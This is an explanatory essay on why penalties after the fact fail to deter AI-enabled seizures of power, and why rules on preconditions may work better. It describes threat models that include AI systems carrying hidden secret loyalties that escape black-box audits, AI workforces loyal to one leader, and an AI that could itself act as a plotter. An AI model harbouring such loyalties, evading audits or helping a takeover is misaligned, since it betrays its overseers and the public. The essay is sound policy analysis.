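# Why ex post liability cannot deter a successful AI-enabled seizure of power

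## AI-enabled seizures of power and the two kinds of legal rule

Criminal law discourages most offences by threatening punishment afterwards. But someone who takes control of a state also controls the police, prosecutors and judges who would punish them, so the threat does little to deter a person who expects to succeed. Advanced AI may make such a takeover possible for a very small group. One proposal is therefore that lawmakers regulate what comes before a takeover, such as who may use the most dangerous AI systems and who may inspect them, instead of relying on penalties afterwards.

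### What counts as a seizure of power

A seizure of power means taking control of a state outside its lawful procedures. Outsiders can do this, as can army officers or a sitting president who removes the legal limits on the office. Political scientists who count coups often use a narrower definition. Powell and Thyne's widely used dataset includes only illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other insiders to remove the sitting executive, so it leaves out a president who breaks the constitution to stay in office.

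Chile in 1973 meets both definitions. On 11 September the armed forces attacked the presidential palace, and President Salvador Allende died as they took it. Two days later General Augusto Pinochet became president. He then dismantled Congress and outlawed many left-wing parties, and 46 years of democratic rule ended, according to the US State Department's *The Allende Years and the Pinochet Coup, 1969–1973*.

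A self-coup is a seizure of power by someone who already holds high office lawfully. Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, carried one out on 5 April 1992. Soldiers shut Congress, and troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice. Over the next eighteen days, Fujimori's decrees removed 13 Supreme Court justices, all eight members of the constitutional court and 130 other people, including judges and prosecutors, according to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Peru* (1993). The decree against those 130 also barred the judges from contesting it by amparo, a court petition that protects constitutional rights. Security forces twice stopped the wife of the former president Alan García from filing a petition on his behalf. The new government also raised the penalties for assuming public functions without authority. Numerous sources told the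 commission that the government meant to use this law against opposition politicians, though some thought it might one day be used against the government itself.

Self-coups are not rare. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, verified 147 between 1950 and 2022, counting only sudden and illegal moves by a sitting leader. Other writers include slower takeovers. In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, gave Venezuela as the best case study. It was a healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and an authoritarian state by 2020, with no obvious date for the change. A slow takeover is harder for the law to handle because many of the steps may be lawful individually, and the leader's loyalists may sit on the courts by the time the steps together could be called a crime.

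The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies. Ordinary criminal law has a chance to punish the plotters when a coup fails, so the argument that no one is left to punish them applies to the 472 successes. Even for those, the argument needs a stricter definition of success than the usual one. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the perpetrators hold power for seven days, which is weak evidence of who will control the prosecutors ten years later.

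### What advanced AI changes

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, advanced AI does work that would otherwise need many willing people or rare expertise. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published by the research organisation Forethought in April 2025, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about heads of state, military officials, and the leaders of the projects that build the most capable AI. They make no claim about how many such people would want to seize power, but they think that AI better than the top human experts at skills like weapons development, strategy and hacking would let one person or a handful of people seize power even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

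One is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) writes that the most capable subordinates are also the best placed to betray a ruler, so rulers hire for loyalty and end up governing badly. Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers autocrats a way to watch their underlings more closely or replace them, though the title suggests Gunitsky doubts this will go smoothly. Elected leaders face similar limits. Human limitations still constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, but in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI eliminates those limitations.

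A leader wouldn't have to automate the whole army to seize power. Small forces have succeeded before when everyone else didn't intervene; Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. A loyal AI workforce may also be legal. Davidson suggested on AXRP that current US law might well permit robot soldiers that just follow the commander in chief. If that's right, nobody commits an offence until the robots receive an unlawful order, and by then the person giving it has an army that will obey.

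Another risk factor is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Davidson and colleagues think a company executive is the most likely person to plant one. Once the AI systems that do a company's research have such a loyalty, they could build it into their successors, and an army or ministry could eventually buy a compromised system without knowing it.

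*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with deliberate secret loyalties, at three scales. It tests them with black-box audits, in which an auditor can question a model but can't look inside it. Detection improved when the auditors knew whom the model favoured, but it stayed low overall. Checking the training data for poisoned samples worked reliably. These loyalties were narrow, whereas Davidson and colleagues have in mind systems that pursue their controller's interests flexibly, across many situations. A narrow loyalty is presumably easier to build, and may also be easier to hide because it affects behaviour so seldom. It is hard to know how far the result applies to the more flexible systems.

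The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to decisive capabilities. A few people might control AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking or military research, either because their project is ahead of its rivals or because they have kept its best systems for themselves. An executive could demand unmonitored access citing productivity, or a head of state could do so citing national security. Control of hardware is already concentrated, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google holding over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the 2026 essay *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*.

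These factors reinforce one another. For example, a chief executive with exclusive access to AI that can do AI research could plant secret loyalties that nobody else has the skill to find. Davidson and colleagues stressed in 2025 that all the risk factors required much more advanced AI than existed then, and that the two kinds of loyalty also required governments and militaries to deploy such AI in earnest.

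Part of the capability has arrived by December 2026. In June, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that AI systems can find weaknesses in a huge range of important software, and that developers have to use AI to patch them fast enough. Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos, which finds and exploits such weaknesses on its own, too dangerous for public release. Anthropic then chose which outside organisations could use it. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* treats that choice as the more immediate danger because, although a private company acted responsibly, no public rule governed its choice.

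Fully exclusive access would require a bigger lead than any company had in mid-2026, when Cotra estimated that the top few were within months of one another. She also thought that AI speeding up its own development could make the situation extremely precarious.

The law does not constrain the three kinds of actor equally. The pseudonymous *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These figures combine gut estimates with a simple model, so they are rough.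 A state can still enforce its laws against a company leader, but a head of government may command the enforcers from the start.

### Liability and precondition rules

States regulate driving in two ways. People must pass a test and get a licence before they drive on the road. If a driver causes a crash, a court can order the driver to pay damages and, if the driving was bad enough, impose a prison sentence.

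Damages and prison are examples of ex post liability, meaning criminal, civil or regulatory penalties that follow a harm. A licensing requirement is a precondition rule, which lawyers also call an ex ante rule. For a seizure of power, a precondition rule is a legal duty that applies before any seizure and concerns what would make one possible. For example, it might limit who can remove a model's safeguards or give outside inspectors the right to see the training data.

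Liability works mainly through deterrence, which prevents an act by making its expected penalty (roughly, the size of the penalty times the chance of suffering it) larger than its expected gain. This makes sense for road accidents because even the worst crash leaves the courts intact, and the driver who caused it can't dismiss the judge the way Fujimori could.

The contrast between the two kinds of rule is less sharp than it looks, though. Police fine people for driving without a licence even when nobody is harmed. That fine is also a punishment after the fact, but it punishes the unlicensed driving rather than a crash.

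Now suppose a statute requires two senior employees to approve any use of an AI model without its safeguards, and an executive goes around it. A regulator can fine the company a month later. The fine comes after the breach but before any seizure, while there is still a regulator to impose it and a court to hear the appeal. So precondition rules mostly don't do away with punishment. They attach it to an earlier act. (There are partial exceptions, such as a legal duty to build AI agents that refuse unlawful orders: if the design works, the refusal itself needs no judge.)

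Attempt liability, which punishes trying or conspiring to do something whether or not it succeeds, can also take effect early. Prosecutors can charge plotters before a coup is over, but they have to prove that there was a plot, whereas a regulator who discovers an unauthorised login may have to prove only that the login occurred.

The timing of enforcement and the proof it requires therefore matter more than whether a penalty is called liability or regulation. A threat that depends on an independent court can deter only if that court will still exist when the case is heard. A rule that lets officials act on a small, visible breach gives them more time than one that makes them wait for evidence of treason.

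### Plotters and suppliers

Liability can fall on the people who plot a seizure of power or on the firm whose AI model they use. The argument that no one would be left to impose liability after a successful seizure applies differently to each.

Plotters weigh an enormous prize against a punishment they will suffer only if they fail. Raising the sentence from twenty years to life does little to deter those who feel sure of success, since they don't expect to serve either.

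A company that sells AI to a general gains only a customer, which is less than the general stands to gain from a coup. Lawmakers want the company to take ordinary care by vetting buyers, keeping logs, and refusing requests to remove safeguards. It has no particular reason to expect a customer's coup to succeed. If the coup fails, or if someone misuses the model for a smaller crime first, the company may face a court that still functions. The threat of liability can therefore affect its conduct long before any seizure.

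But liability can only deter suppliers so much, because no company could compensate a population for the loss of its government. A defendant is judgment-proof when it can't pay, or nobody can make it pay, the full penalty the law would impose. Once a firm faces bankruptcy anyway, a larger potential bill gives it no further financial reason to be careful. This would be true even if every court still functioned. After a successful seizure, the new rulers would also be unlikely to prosecute a company for helping them.

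Sometimes the plotter heads the company that supplies the AI. A fine on the company then hurts shareholders and staff who may have known nothing about the plot, although the prospect of a fine might lead the board to watch its chief executive more closely. If the plotter is a head of state, the supplier's customer is also the government that regulates it.

### Where the disagreement lies

According to the argument from missing punishers, a successful seizure of power removes the people who would punish it, so later penalties can't deter anyone confident of success. Those who accept this argument usually also hold that law should govern the preconditions for a seizure: access to dangerous capabilities, capability thresholds (measured levels of AI ability at which legal duties begin), the distribution of control over decisive systems, and audit rights.

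Defenders of liability reply that a seizure takes time and usually requires accomplices, and that until it succeeds, the courts can still impose penalties, so the threat of them can deter. Sceptics of precondition rules doubt that these would work any better against the people most able to seize power. Davidson and colleagues, who favour such rules, concede that a powerful leader could remove many of their proposed safeguards while seizing power.

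These positions differ on four questions of fact. Do people who successfully seize power escape punishment, or are they punished later? Does fear of punishment deter the people whose cooperation a seizure requires, such as officers and engineers? Are unlawful steps discovered while courts can still act? Do controls on preconditions constrain the people they apply to, even when some of those people can rewrite the controls?

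## The argument that a successful seizure removes its own punishers

In full, the argument from missing punishers goes like this:

1. The threat of a penalty deters a self-interested person only if the penalty they expect to suffer outweighs the gain they expect to make.
2. Nobody can count on a legal penalty unless officials independent of the offender (police, prosecutors, judges, regulators) are there to impose it.
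3. Someone who succeeds in seizing power removes those officials or takes control of them.
4. That control lasts for as long as the person cares about.
5. Some people who could use advanced AI to seize power would expect to succeed.
6. So the threat of a penalty afterwards does not deter those people.

Three of the premises are empirical: the winner captures the officials, the capture lasts, and some plotters expect to win. The other two are close to definitions of deterrence and legal punishment, although how many plotters are self-interested is also an empirical question. Fujimori's purge of Peru's courts fits the claim about capture, but it is not evidence of how long such control lasts.

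If "success" includes capturing the courts, winners escape punishment by definition, but success becomes harder to achieve and fewer plotters can be confident of it. Suppose a general has a 90% chance of taking the capital and, after that, a 50% chance of controlling the courts for good. The general's chance of success in this sense is 45%, so he still has plenty to fear from the law.

AI might make plotters more confident of success. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their most advanced systems internally, warns that governments have little oversight of what these systems can do, which would help plotters act secretly and fast. An AI-enabled plot would also involve fewer people who might betray it. But nobody has yet seized power this way, so a sensible plotter would still have doubts about the plan.

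In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer makes a parallel argument about proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer objects that a ban defined by its outcome can't apply until the outcome has happened, and by then no one is left to enforce it. A seizure of power, by contrast, may leave all the judges alive and some still in their posts, so the argument there depends on whom they obey.

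The conclusion also covers only penalties imposed after a successful seizure, and only their effect on people who expect to succeed. The policy that usually accompanies it, rules on the preconditions for a seizure, needs the further premise that such rules would work better on the same people.

### Harington, Hobbes and Kant

The idea is at least four centuries old. The English courtier Sir John Harington wrote in a couplet that treason never prospers because "if it prosper, none dare call it treason". In a letter to Prince Henry, the heir of James I, which appears in *Nugae Antiquae*, Harington credits the lines only to "a poet", but the Digital Miscellanies Index entry for *Treason doth never prosper what's the reason* lists him as the author with complete confidence.

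The same letter gives an example from Harington's own family. His ancestor Sir James Harington helped to capture King Henry VI during the Wars of the Roses, and the House of York rewarded him with lands in the north. Sir James was eventually punished by the next victor, Henry VII, who took the lands away after winning the crown at the battle of Bosworth. Harington put the family's loss at 25 manors.

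In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people will keep their agreements only if some power can threaten them with "some punishment greater than the benefit they expect" from a breach. This is the first premise of the argument. Hobbes then considers an objector, the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so pays. The Foole's best case is a crime that puts the criminal beyond everyone else's power, such as gaining a kingdom.

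Hobbes replies that the attempt was unwise even if it succeeded, not that the new king would face punishment. The attempt could be expected to end in the rebel's own destruction, and surviving by luck doesn't make the decision wise. He also argues that people need confederates to survive, and that someone who openly thinks it reasonable to cheat their confederates can stay among them only if they make a mistake. Rebellion is also unwise because a successful rebel teaches others to take the throne in the same way.

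Most of this depends on facts about Hobbes's world. He thought that a rebel could not reasonably expect success, and elsewhere in the book he wrote that very few who start such upheavals live to see their new order established. But in the Cline Center's register of modern coups, slightly more than half of those that went ahead succeeded, at least at first. If AI could do the work of human supporters, as Davidson and colleagues expect of sufficiently advanced systems, the plotter would depend much less on confederates. The danger from imitators would remain, although a ruler with a loyal AI army might not worry about them much. Hobbes seems to have seen what follows if the odds change, since he wrote that ambition and greed lead to crime whenever "the hope of impunity appears".

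Immanuel Kant went further in the 1797 work translated as *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, denying that the people could have any legal right to resist the supreme power in a state. He argued that anyone with the authority to restrain that power would need to be at least as strong, and would then be the supreme power themselves. He also argued that everyone who might judge a dispute between the people and their sovereign would be a party to it. He concluded that no one can punish a head of state, though the head of state may lose the office.

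Kant called even the slightest attempt to overthrow the sovereign high treason and allowed the death penalty for it. Yet he held that once a revolution has succeeded and founded a new constitution, subjects have a duty to adapt themselves "to the new order of things", even though it began unlawfully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* explains that the new regime now has the right to rule because it is in fact a state authority. Kant valued having such an authority because he thought that people without a state have only their private judgments of right and wrong, and nobody to settle their disputes.

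Kant did not think that winning made a revolution just. He held that a deposed monarch who fights to return keeps his rights, because the rebellion against him was unjust from the start. Kant thus distinguishes whether the act was wrong from whether anyone will say so, while Harington's joke runs the two together. Only whether anyone will say so matters for deterrence. If Kant was right, a judge who kept their post through a seizure would have a duty to obey the new ruler, and so should not put the ruler on trial even if it were safe. The result would be the same even if few judges accepted his theory, because fear would be enough to stop the others.

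### A model of the plotter's choice

Hobbes's claim that rebellion is a bad bet can be put into a formula. Suppose a plotter has a chance *p* of success and would gain *G* from it. If the attempt fails, there is a chance *q* that the authorities punish the plotter, and the penalty costs the plotter *S*. If the attempt succeeds, there is no penalty. The expected gain is then *pG*, the expected penalty is (1 − *p*)*qS*, and the threat deters only if

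*pG* < (1 − *p*)*qS*

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody can measure the value of ruling a country in the same units as a prison sentence. Suppose the gain is 100, the penalty is 200, and the authorities punish 80% of those who fail. A plotter with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of 50 and an expected penalty of 80, and so does not act. With a 70% chance, the expected gain is 70 and the expected penalty is only 48, so the plotter goes ahead. The expected gain and penalty are equal when the chance of success is 160/260, so the penalty deters only when that chance is below about 62%.

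Lawmakers might respond with harsher sentences. To deter a given plotter, *S* has to be greater than *pG* divided by (1 − *p*)*q*. As *p* approaches 1, the divisor shrinks towards zero, and the penalty needed grows without limit:

| Chance of success | Penalty needed to deter (gain = 100, 80% of failures punished) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 125 |
| 70% | 292 |
| 80% | 500 |
| 90% | 1,125 |
| 95% | 2,375 |
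| 99% | 12,375 |

Real penalties fall well short of this, because a state can do no more than take someone's property and imprison or execute them. Even below that limit, at a 95% chance of success, raising the penalty from 200 to 300 adds only 4 to the expected penalty, against an expected gain of 95.

Better policing also has a modest effect. If the authorities punished every failed plotter, the break-even chance would rise from 0.62 to 0.67. Doubling the penalty instead would raise it to 0.76. The prize would be smaller if, as Hobbes pointed out, a successful plotter had to fear imitators. If the danger of being overthrown by them halved the value of winning, the break-even chance would again be 0.76. The lack of a penalty after success matters far more than these adjustments. With the original numbers, a better than even chance of eventually suffering the full penalty would deter even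 a plotter who was certain to win.

Economists have used much the same formula to study dictatorships. *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution* (Apolte 2015) reconstructs the work of Tullock, who from 1971 treated coups as choices by individuals with something to gain or lose. In Apolte's version, too, people face punishment for disloyalty only if the government survives to impose it.

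Apolte adds that the chance of success depends on what people believe about each other. When officials think more of their colleagues are disloyal, the government looks less likely to survive, so the expected penalty for joining the disloyal side falls and more officials join it. This process dies out below a critical level, but above it disloyalty spreads until everyone in the group has switched. The government could in theory stop the spread by raising the penalty, but it may not be able to enforce a large enough increase. A threat that deterred officials for years can therefore stop working within days, even if the law hasn't changed.

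Someone who had replaced those officials with AI systems wouldn't need to wait for loyalties to shift. The research organisation LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that AI systems doing government work "would not fear criminal liability", whereas soldiers and civil servants have an independent duty to obey the law and lack many of the commander in chief's legal protections. Other people's fear of punishment is part of what keeps *p* low today. If AI systems take over their jobs, *p* rises, and the penalty aimed at the leader also deters the leader less.

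### When plotters are idealists, gamblers or mistaken

The formula assumes that plotters care only about themselves, are neutral about risk, and judge their chances correctly. The assumption about risk is the easiest to relax. Apolte multiplies the penalty by a factor that varies from person to person and can represent aversion to risk. In the example, the break-even chance is 0.76 for a cautious plotter who counts the penalty double and 0.44 for a gambler who counts it at half, but neither is deterred when success is certain.

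Ideological plotters are harder to handle because their motives differ. Some want the same result as a selfish plotter but value it far more, perhaps because they think they are saving the nation. If winning is worth 1,000 to them instead of 100, the penalty stops deterring them once their chance of success reaches 14%. Others value taking part in itself. Apolte calls this expressive behaviour, and gives the feeling of having been part of a historical moment as an example of its reward. Plotters receive that reward even if they lose, so if they value it at 100, the penalty stops deterring them at a 37.5% chance of success. However, Apolte expects such rewards to be worth less than a government post. If taking part is worth 20, the same penalty deters until the chance of success reaches 87.5%.

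Moral conviction can also hold people back. An officer who believes in the constitution may refuse to join a coup that would certainly succeed, and the formula leaves this out. Hobbes thought fear was the passion to rely on, since pride in keeping one's word was too rare, particularly among people who pursue wealth and command. Tännsjö (2007) notes that a related puzzle, the paradox of revolution, assumes selfish motives. It concludes that everyone should stay at home and let others take the risks. The puzzle also assumes that each person's contribution is insignificant, which would not be true of the leader of a small AI-enabled plot, since the seizure would not happen without them.

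Overconfidence weakens deterrence even when the real odds stay the same. A penalty of 84 would deter a plotter who knew their chance of success was 40%, but if the same plotter believed it was 80%, the penalty would have to exceed 500. With a penalty of 200, the overconfident plotter goes ahead and will probably fail. The courts can then punish them, but the threat of punishment did not prevent the attempt. Deterrence depends on the odds a plotter believes they face, so the argument from missing punishers also applies to some failed attempts, where the plotters were sure they would win.

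The plotter might be an AI system, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* lists among the actors that could conduct a coup, alone or with people. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) describes deterrence as working on an adversary that can perceive threats, weigh consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment. Legal liability might have no effect on an uncontrolled AI that could copy itself and secure its own computing power. Precondition rules aimed at human intentions would also work poorly in that case.

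### Judgment-proof injurers and disappearing defendants

Lawyers and economists have studied weak penalties for decades, mostly in the law of accidents. The best-known result concerns people who can't afford to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers an injurer who owns $30,000 and might cause $100,000 of harm. A court can take only the $30,000, so the injurer treats the accident as though it did $30,000 of harm.

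The model has four variables: the injurer's level of care, the probability of an accident, the size of the harm and the injurer's assets. More care makes an accident less likely, but with diminishing returns. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. An injurer who has to pay for all the harm faces the same total and chooses that level. An injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm can lose only those assets, so they minimise the cost of care plus the expected loss of their assets, and take too little care.

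Suppose a precaution costs $2,500 worth of effort and cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. It prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But the injurer with $30,000 saves only 5% of that, or $1,500, so they don't take it. Shavell proves that under strict liability, where the injurer pays whether or not they were careless, people whose assets are below a certain low level take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

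The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. In the example, taking the precaution costs $2,500 and removes all liability. Skipping it leaves a 10% chance of losing $30,000, an expected cost of $3,000. The injurer now takes care, even though they could never pay the full damages.

People with few assets also engage in too much risky activity, however careful they are. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses, because its assets limit its expected penalty. Such companies have little reason to buy full liability insurance, since much of the premium would pay for losses they would never have to bear. The law can force them to buy it, but then a company may take less care than before if its insurer can't observe how well it trains its staff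 or inspects its equipment. Shavell also discusses direct safety regulation, extending liability to parent companies, and prison for people who wouldn't be deterred by the risk of losing their assets alone.

A person can also escape liability by never reaching court. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this from having too few assets to pay, which earlier writers had treated as the same problem. Limited assets cap what an injurer pays, whereas a chance of avoiding court reduces the expected payment proportionally.

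In the simplest model, the difference has no effect on behaviour. The precaution saves $1,500 both for the injurer who owns $30,000 and for a rich injurer with a 30% chance of having to pay for $100,000 of harm. Their incentives differ when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability. The injurer who owns $30,000 gains nothing by reducing the damage from $100,000 to $60,000, since they lose everything they own either way. The rich injurer does gain, because their expected payment falls from $30,000 to $18,000. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that in this case the injurer with limited assets takes either no care or the ideal amount.

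The two problems, limited assets and the chance of avoiding court, can also partly cancel out. When injurers pay for precautions with money that would otherwise go to victims, limited assets sometimes lead them to take too much care, because a court can't take what they have already spent on safety. A chance of avoiding court reduces their care, possibly to the right level.

Higher damages help with only one of the two problems, which is that some wrongdoers aren't caught. If courts catch 30% of wrongdoers, they can in principle restore the incentive to take care by making those they catch pay a little over three times the harm. Raising damages adds no deterrence for someone who couldn't pay the original amount.

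### How a seizure differs from an accident

Like a defendant who can't pay, a coup plotter faces a limited penalty, and like a wrongdoer who never reaches court, he may escape it. If a plot has a 95% chance of success, success brings no punishment, and 80% of failed plotters are punished, then a plotter has a 4% chance of being punished. The standard correction divides the harm by that chance, which would make the penalty 25 times the harm, more than any plotter could pay.

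Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan list ordinary reasons why injurers avoid paying: nobody can find them, the cause of the harm is hard to prove, the deadline for suing has passed, or the claim is too small to be worth bringing. In all of these cases a court still exists, and it can hear the case against a missing defendant who turns up. A plotter who successfully seizes power is easy to find, but escapes liability for a new reason, which is that no independent court remains to hear the case.

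It has also disappeared because the seizure succeeded. Anything that makes a seizure more likely to succeed also makes punishment less likely. In the example above, raising the chance of success from 50% to 80% lifts the expected gain from 50 to 80 and cuts the expected penalty from 80 to 32. In Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's model, by contrast, the chance of escaping liability is fixed before the injurer decides how careful to be, so causing more harm would not help the injurer escape it.

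Most of the remedies for judgment-proof injurers also assume a court that can enforce them. Compulsory insurance is of little use if the new ruler can cancel the claims against it. Extending liability to a parent company requires someone to sue it, and a prison sentence requires a prosecutor. These remedies would all still work after a failed attempt, because the state that made the rules would still be there to apply them.

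### The supplier firm

A firm that sells AI to a plotter fits the accident model better than the plotter does, because the firm has no stake in the seizure. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines proposals to make AI agents obey the law, lists corporate judgment-proofing as a risk that liability rules for AI could be adapted to address. The disappearance of the courts also affects the firm, though less completely.

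Suppose a firm with $10 billion in assets can spend $2 million on vetting its customers, which reduces the chance that one of them uses its model to attempt a seizure from 2% to 1%. Assume that half of all attempts fail, that courts hold the firm liable after 80% of the failures, and that even a failed attempt does enough damage for that liability to bankrupt the firm. Vetting then saves the firm an expected $40 million in liability, twenty times what it costs. Liability therefore gives the firm a financial reason to vet its customers, even though the firm could never pay for all the harm and no court would hold it liable after a successful coup.

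A costlier precaution gives a different answer. Suppose that the same reduction in risk required the firm to delay a product, at a cost of $500 million. If a successful seizure would do $1 trillion of harm, the delay would be worth at least $5 billion to the public, but the firm would still save only $40 million in liability. It releases the product. (It might hesitate for other reasons, such as what a dictator could do to its owners.)

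The firm's incentive to vet also shrinks as the customer's chance of success rises. If 90% of attempts succeeded, vetting would save $8 million, which is still more than it costs. At 99% it would save $800,000, and the firm would have no financial reason to do it. So a supplier's incentive shrinks more slowly than the plotter's, and for cheap precautions it lasts until success is almost certain. Damages for smaller misuses of the same model would strengthen the supplier's incentive.

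Liability gives the firm little reason to limit damage that already exceeds its assets. Suppose the firm could build a remote shut-off that reduced the harm from a failed attempt from $100 billion to $40 billion. The firm would lose its $10 billion in assets either way, so the shut-off would save it nothing. The firm could also reduce the assets it has at stake by selling its riskiest models through a subsidiary with few assets. This tactic is familiar in accident law, and Shavell notes that courts can respond by holding the parent company liable.

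A negligence rule can give suppliers a stronger reason to vet their customers, since a supplier that vetted properly would owe nothing. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that this advantage can disappear when courts ask, as they usually do, whether the carelessness made a difference. In the $30,000 example, half of the accidents would have happened even with proper care. If the careless injurer pays only for the other half, skipping the precaution costs $1,500 instead of $3,000, and it is once again cheaper to be careless. An AI supplier could similarly argue that the general could have bought a similar model from a competitor. The more alike the leading models are, the easier that would be to believe.

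## The argument for regulating preconditions instead of outcomes

Safety regulation applies before anything has gone wrong, so it doesn't need a court that still functions after the harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, showed that whether regulation controls risk better than liability depends on how much injurers can pay, how likely they are to face a lawsuit, and how much the regulator knows about them.

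### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The set-up resembles Shavell's model of judgment-proof injurers. A firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *a*(*x*), which does harm *h*, so the best level of care minimises *x* + *a*(*x*)*h*. But the firm owns only *y*, and there is only a chance *r* that its victims sue. If liability is the sole control, the firm minimises

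*x* + *a*(*x*) × *r* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

and takes too little care unless its victims are certain to sue and it can pay them in full.

A regulator can instead require every firm to take a certain level of care before it may operate. Shavell assumes that the regulator can't tell how dangerous each firm is, so it has to set one standard for all. The best standard is the one that suits a firm of average danger, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones.

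Suppose that spending *x* million dollars reduces the chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). Half the firms could do $100 million of harm and the other half $10 billion. Each firm has $400 million in assets, and victims sue half the time.

| | Care by a safer firm ($m) | Care by a more dangerous firm ($m) | Average cost of care plus expected harm ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 9 | 99 | 109 |
| Liability alone | 6 | 13 | 370 |
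| One standard for all | 70 | 70 | 141 |

The single standard does much better than liability here, although it makes the safer firms spend almost eight times as much as they should. Adding liability to the standard would achieve nothing, because no firm would spend more than $70 million to avoid a lawsuit.

That changes when liability is stronger. If every firm owned $10 billion and victims sued 80% of the time, the dangerous firms would choose to spend $88 million. The regulator could then cut the standard to $9 million, and the average cost would fall to about $110 million, close to the ideal. Shavell proves more generally that using both regulation and liability is best when liability is weakened but still has some force, and that regulation alone is enough when liability is very weak.

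Liability is a very weak deterrent for a plotter who is confident of success. Nobody can compensate a country for the loss of its government. A plotter with a 99% chance of success, in a state that punishes 80% of those who fail, has only a 0.8% chance of being punished. In Shavell's model, when the chance of a lawsuit is zero, firms take no care and the regulator's standard always does better.

The usual argument for liability is that firms understand their own risks better than any official does. In Shavell's model, the threat of a lawsuit leads a firm that knows it is dangerous to spend more on care. A plotter also knows his intentions better than any official does, but a 0.8% chance of punishment gives him almost no reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit.

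The regulator's lack of information also does less harm here than usual. A single standard fits badly when there are many firms that differ widely, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts only about five frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI. An official who can't tell whether one of the five chief executives is plotting to seize power can require all five to get a second signature before they remove a model's safeguards, which is a small burden on the innocent ones.

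Liability is more effective at deterring suppliers, so Shavell's reasoning supports using both liability and regulation for them. He also considers cases where a regulator knows something about the danger that firms don't. For example, a government might have intelligence about a customer's plans that the supplier lacks. A supplier that underestimates the risk will take too little care, even if it could pay for all the harm, and a standard can correct this.

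Shavell assumes that every firm in the model obeys the standard, which makes the regulator's job easier. But someone planning to overthrow a government would break the standard if they thought nobody would notice.

### What detection does to the plotter's choice

In this example, the same confident plotter seeks a prize worth 100 and faces a penalty of 200. If punishment followed only a failed attempt, it would take a penalty of 12,375 to deter them.

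Now suppose the plot requires a preparatory step that breaks a precondition rule, such as copying a model without its safeguards. Let *d* be the chance that officials discover this step, stop the plot and impose the full penalty. The plotter gets to attempt the seizure only if they don't, so the threat deters when

(1 − *d*)*pG* < *dS* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p*)*qS*

With these numbers and the penalty still at 200, the condition is 99(1 − *d*) < 200*d* + 1.6(1 − *d*), which holds once *d* exceeds about 0.33.

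The plotter's confidence now matters much less. The break-even value of *d* is 0.27 at a 90% chance of success, and it rises only to a third for a plotter who is certain to win once the preparations are complete. The rule deters through detection rather than severity. Without detection, doubling the penalty adds 1.6 to the expected penalty, whereas a one-in-three chance of detection adds about 65.

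This depends on the plotter being unable to avoid the step. If a foreign supplier sells an equivalent model, the plotter can skip the step, and *d* falls to zero. It also depends on the government acting once a plot is discovered. If auditors uncover half of all plots but ministers act on only half of those, *d* is 0.25 and the plotter goes ahead.

Another problem is that companies that break safety rules usually pay fines, which are much milder than the sentence for treason. If the plotter lost only 5 by being discovered, officials would have to catch 95% of plots to deter the attempt. But they would still stop every plot they caught, so precondition rules are useful even against idealists and overconfident plotters.

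Davidson and colleagues give another reason to target opportunities instead of motives. They think the most plausible plotter starts out seeking far less power than a full seizure would bring, and that leaders might consider a seizure only when they see a clear opening. Until then, they have no plot for a penalty to deter. A rule that denies them sole control of a powerful model could keep them from ever considering a seizure.

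### Access controls

Companies tend to design security to stop strangers and junior staff. Davidson and colleagues want it to stop senior executives too, so that none of them can secretly obtain a model without its safeguards. A law could require companies to record every use of their most capable models in a log that no executive can edit, and to have several people approve any request to remove a safeguard or retrain a model. Government agencies that hold such models would have the same duties.

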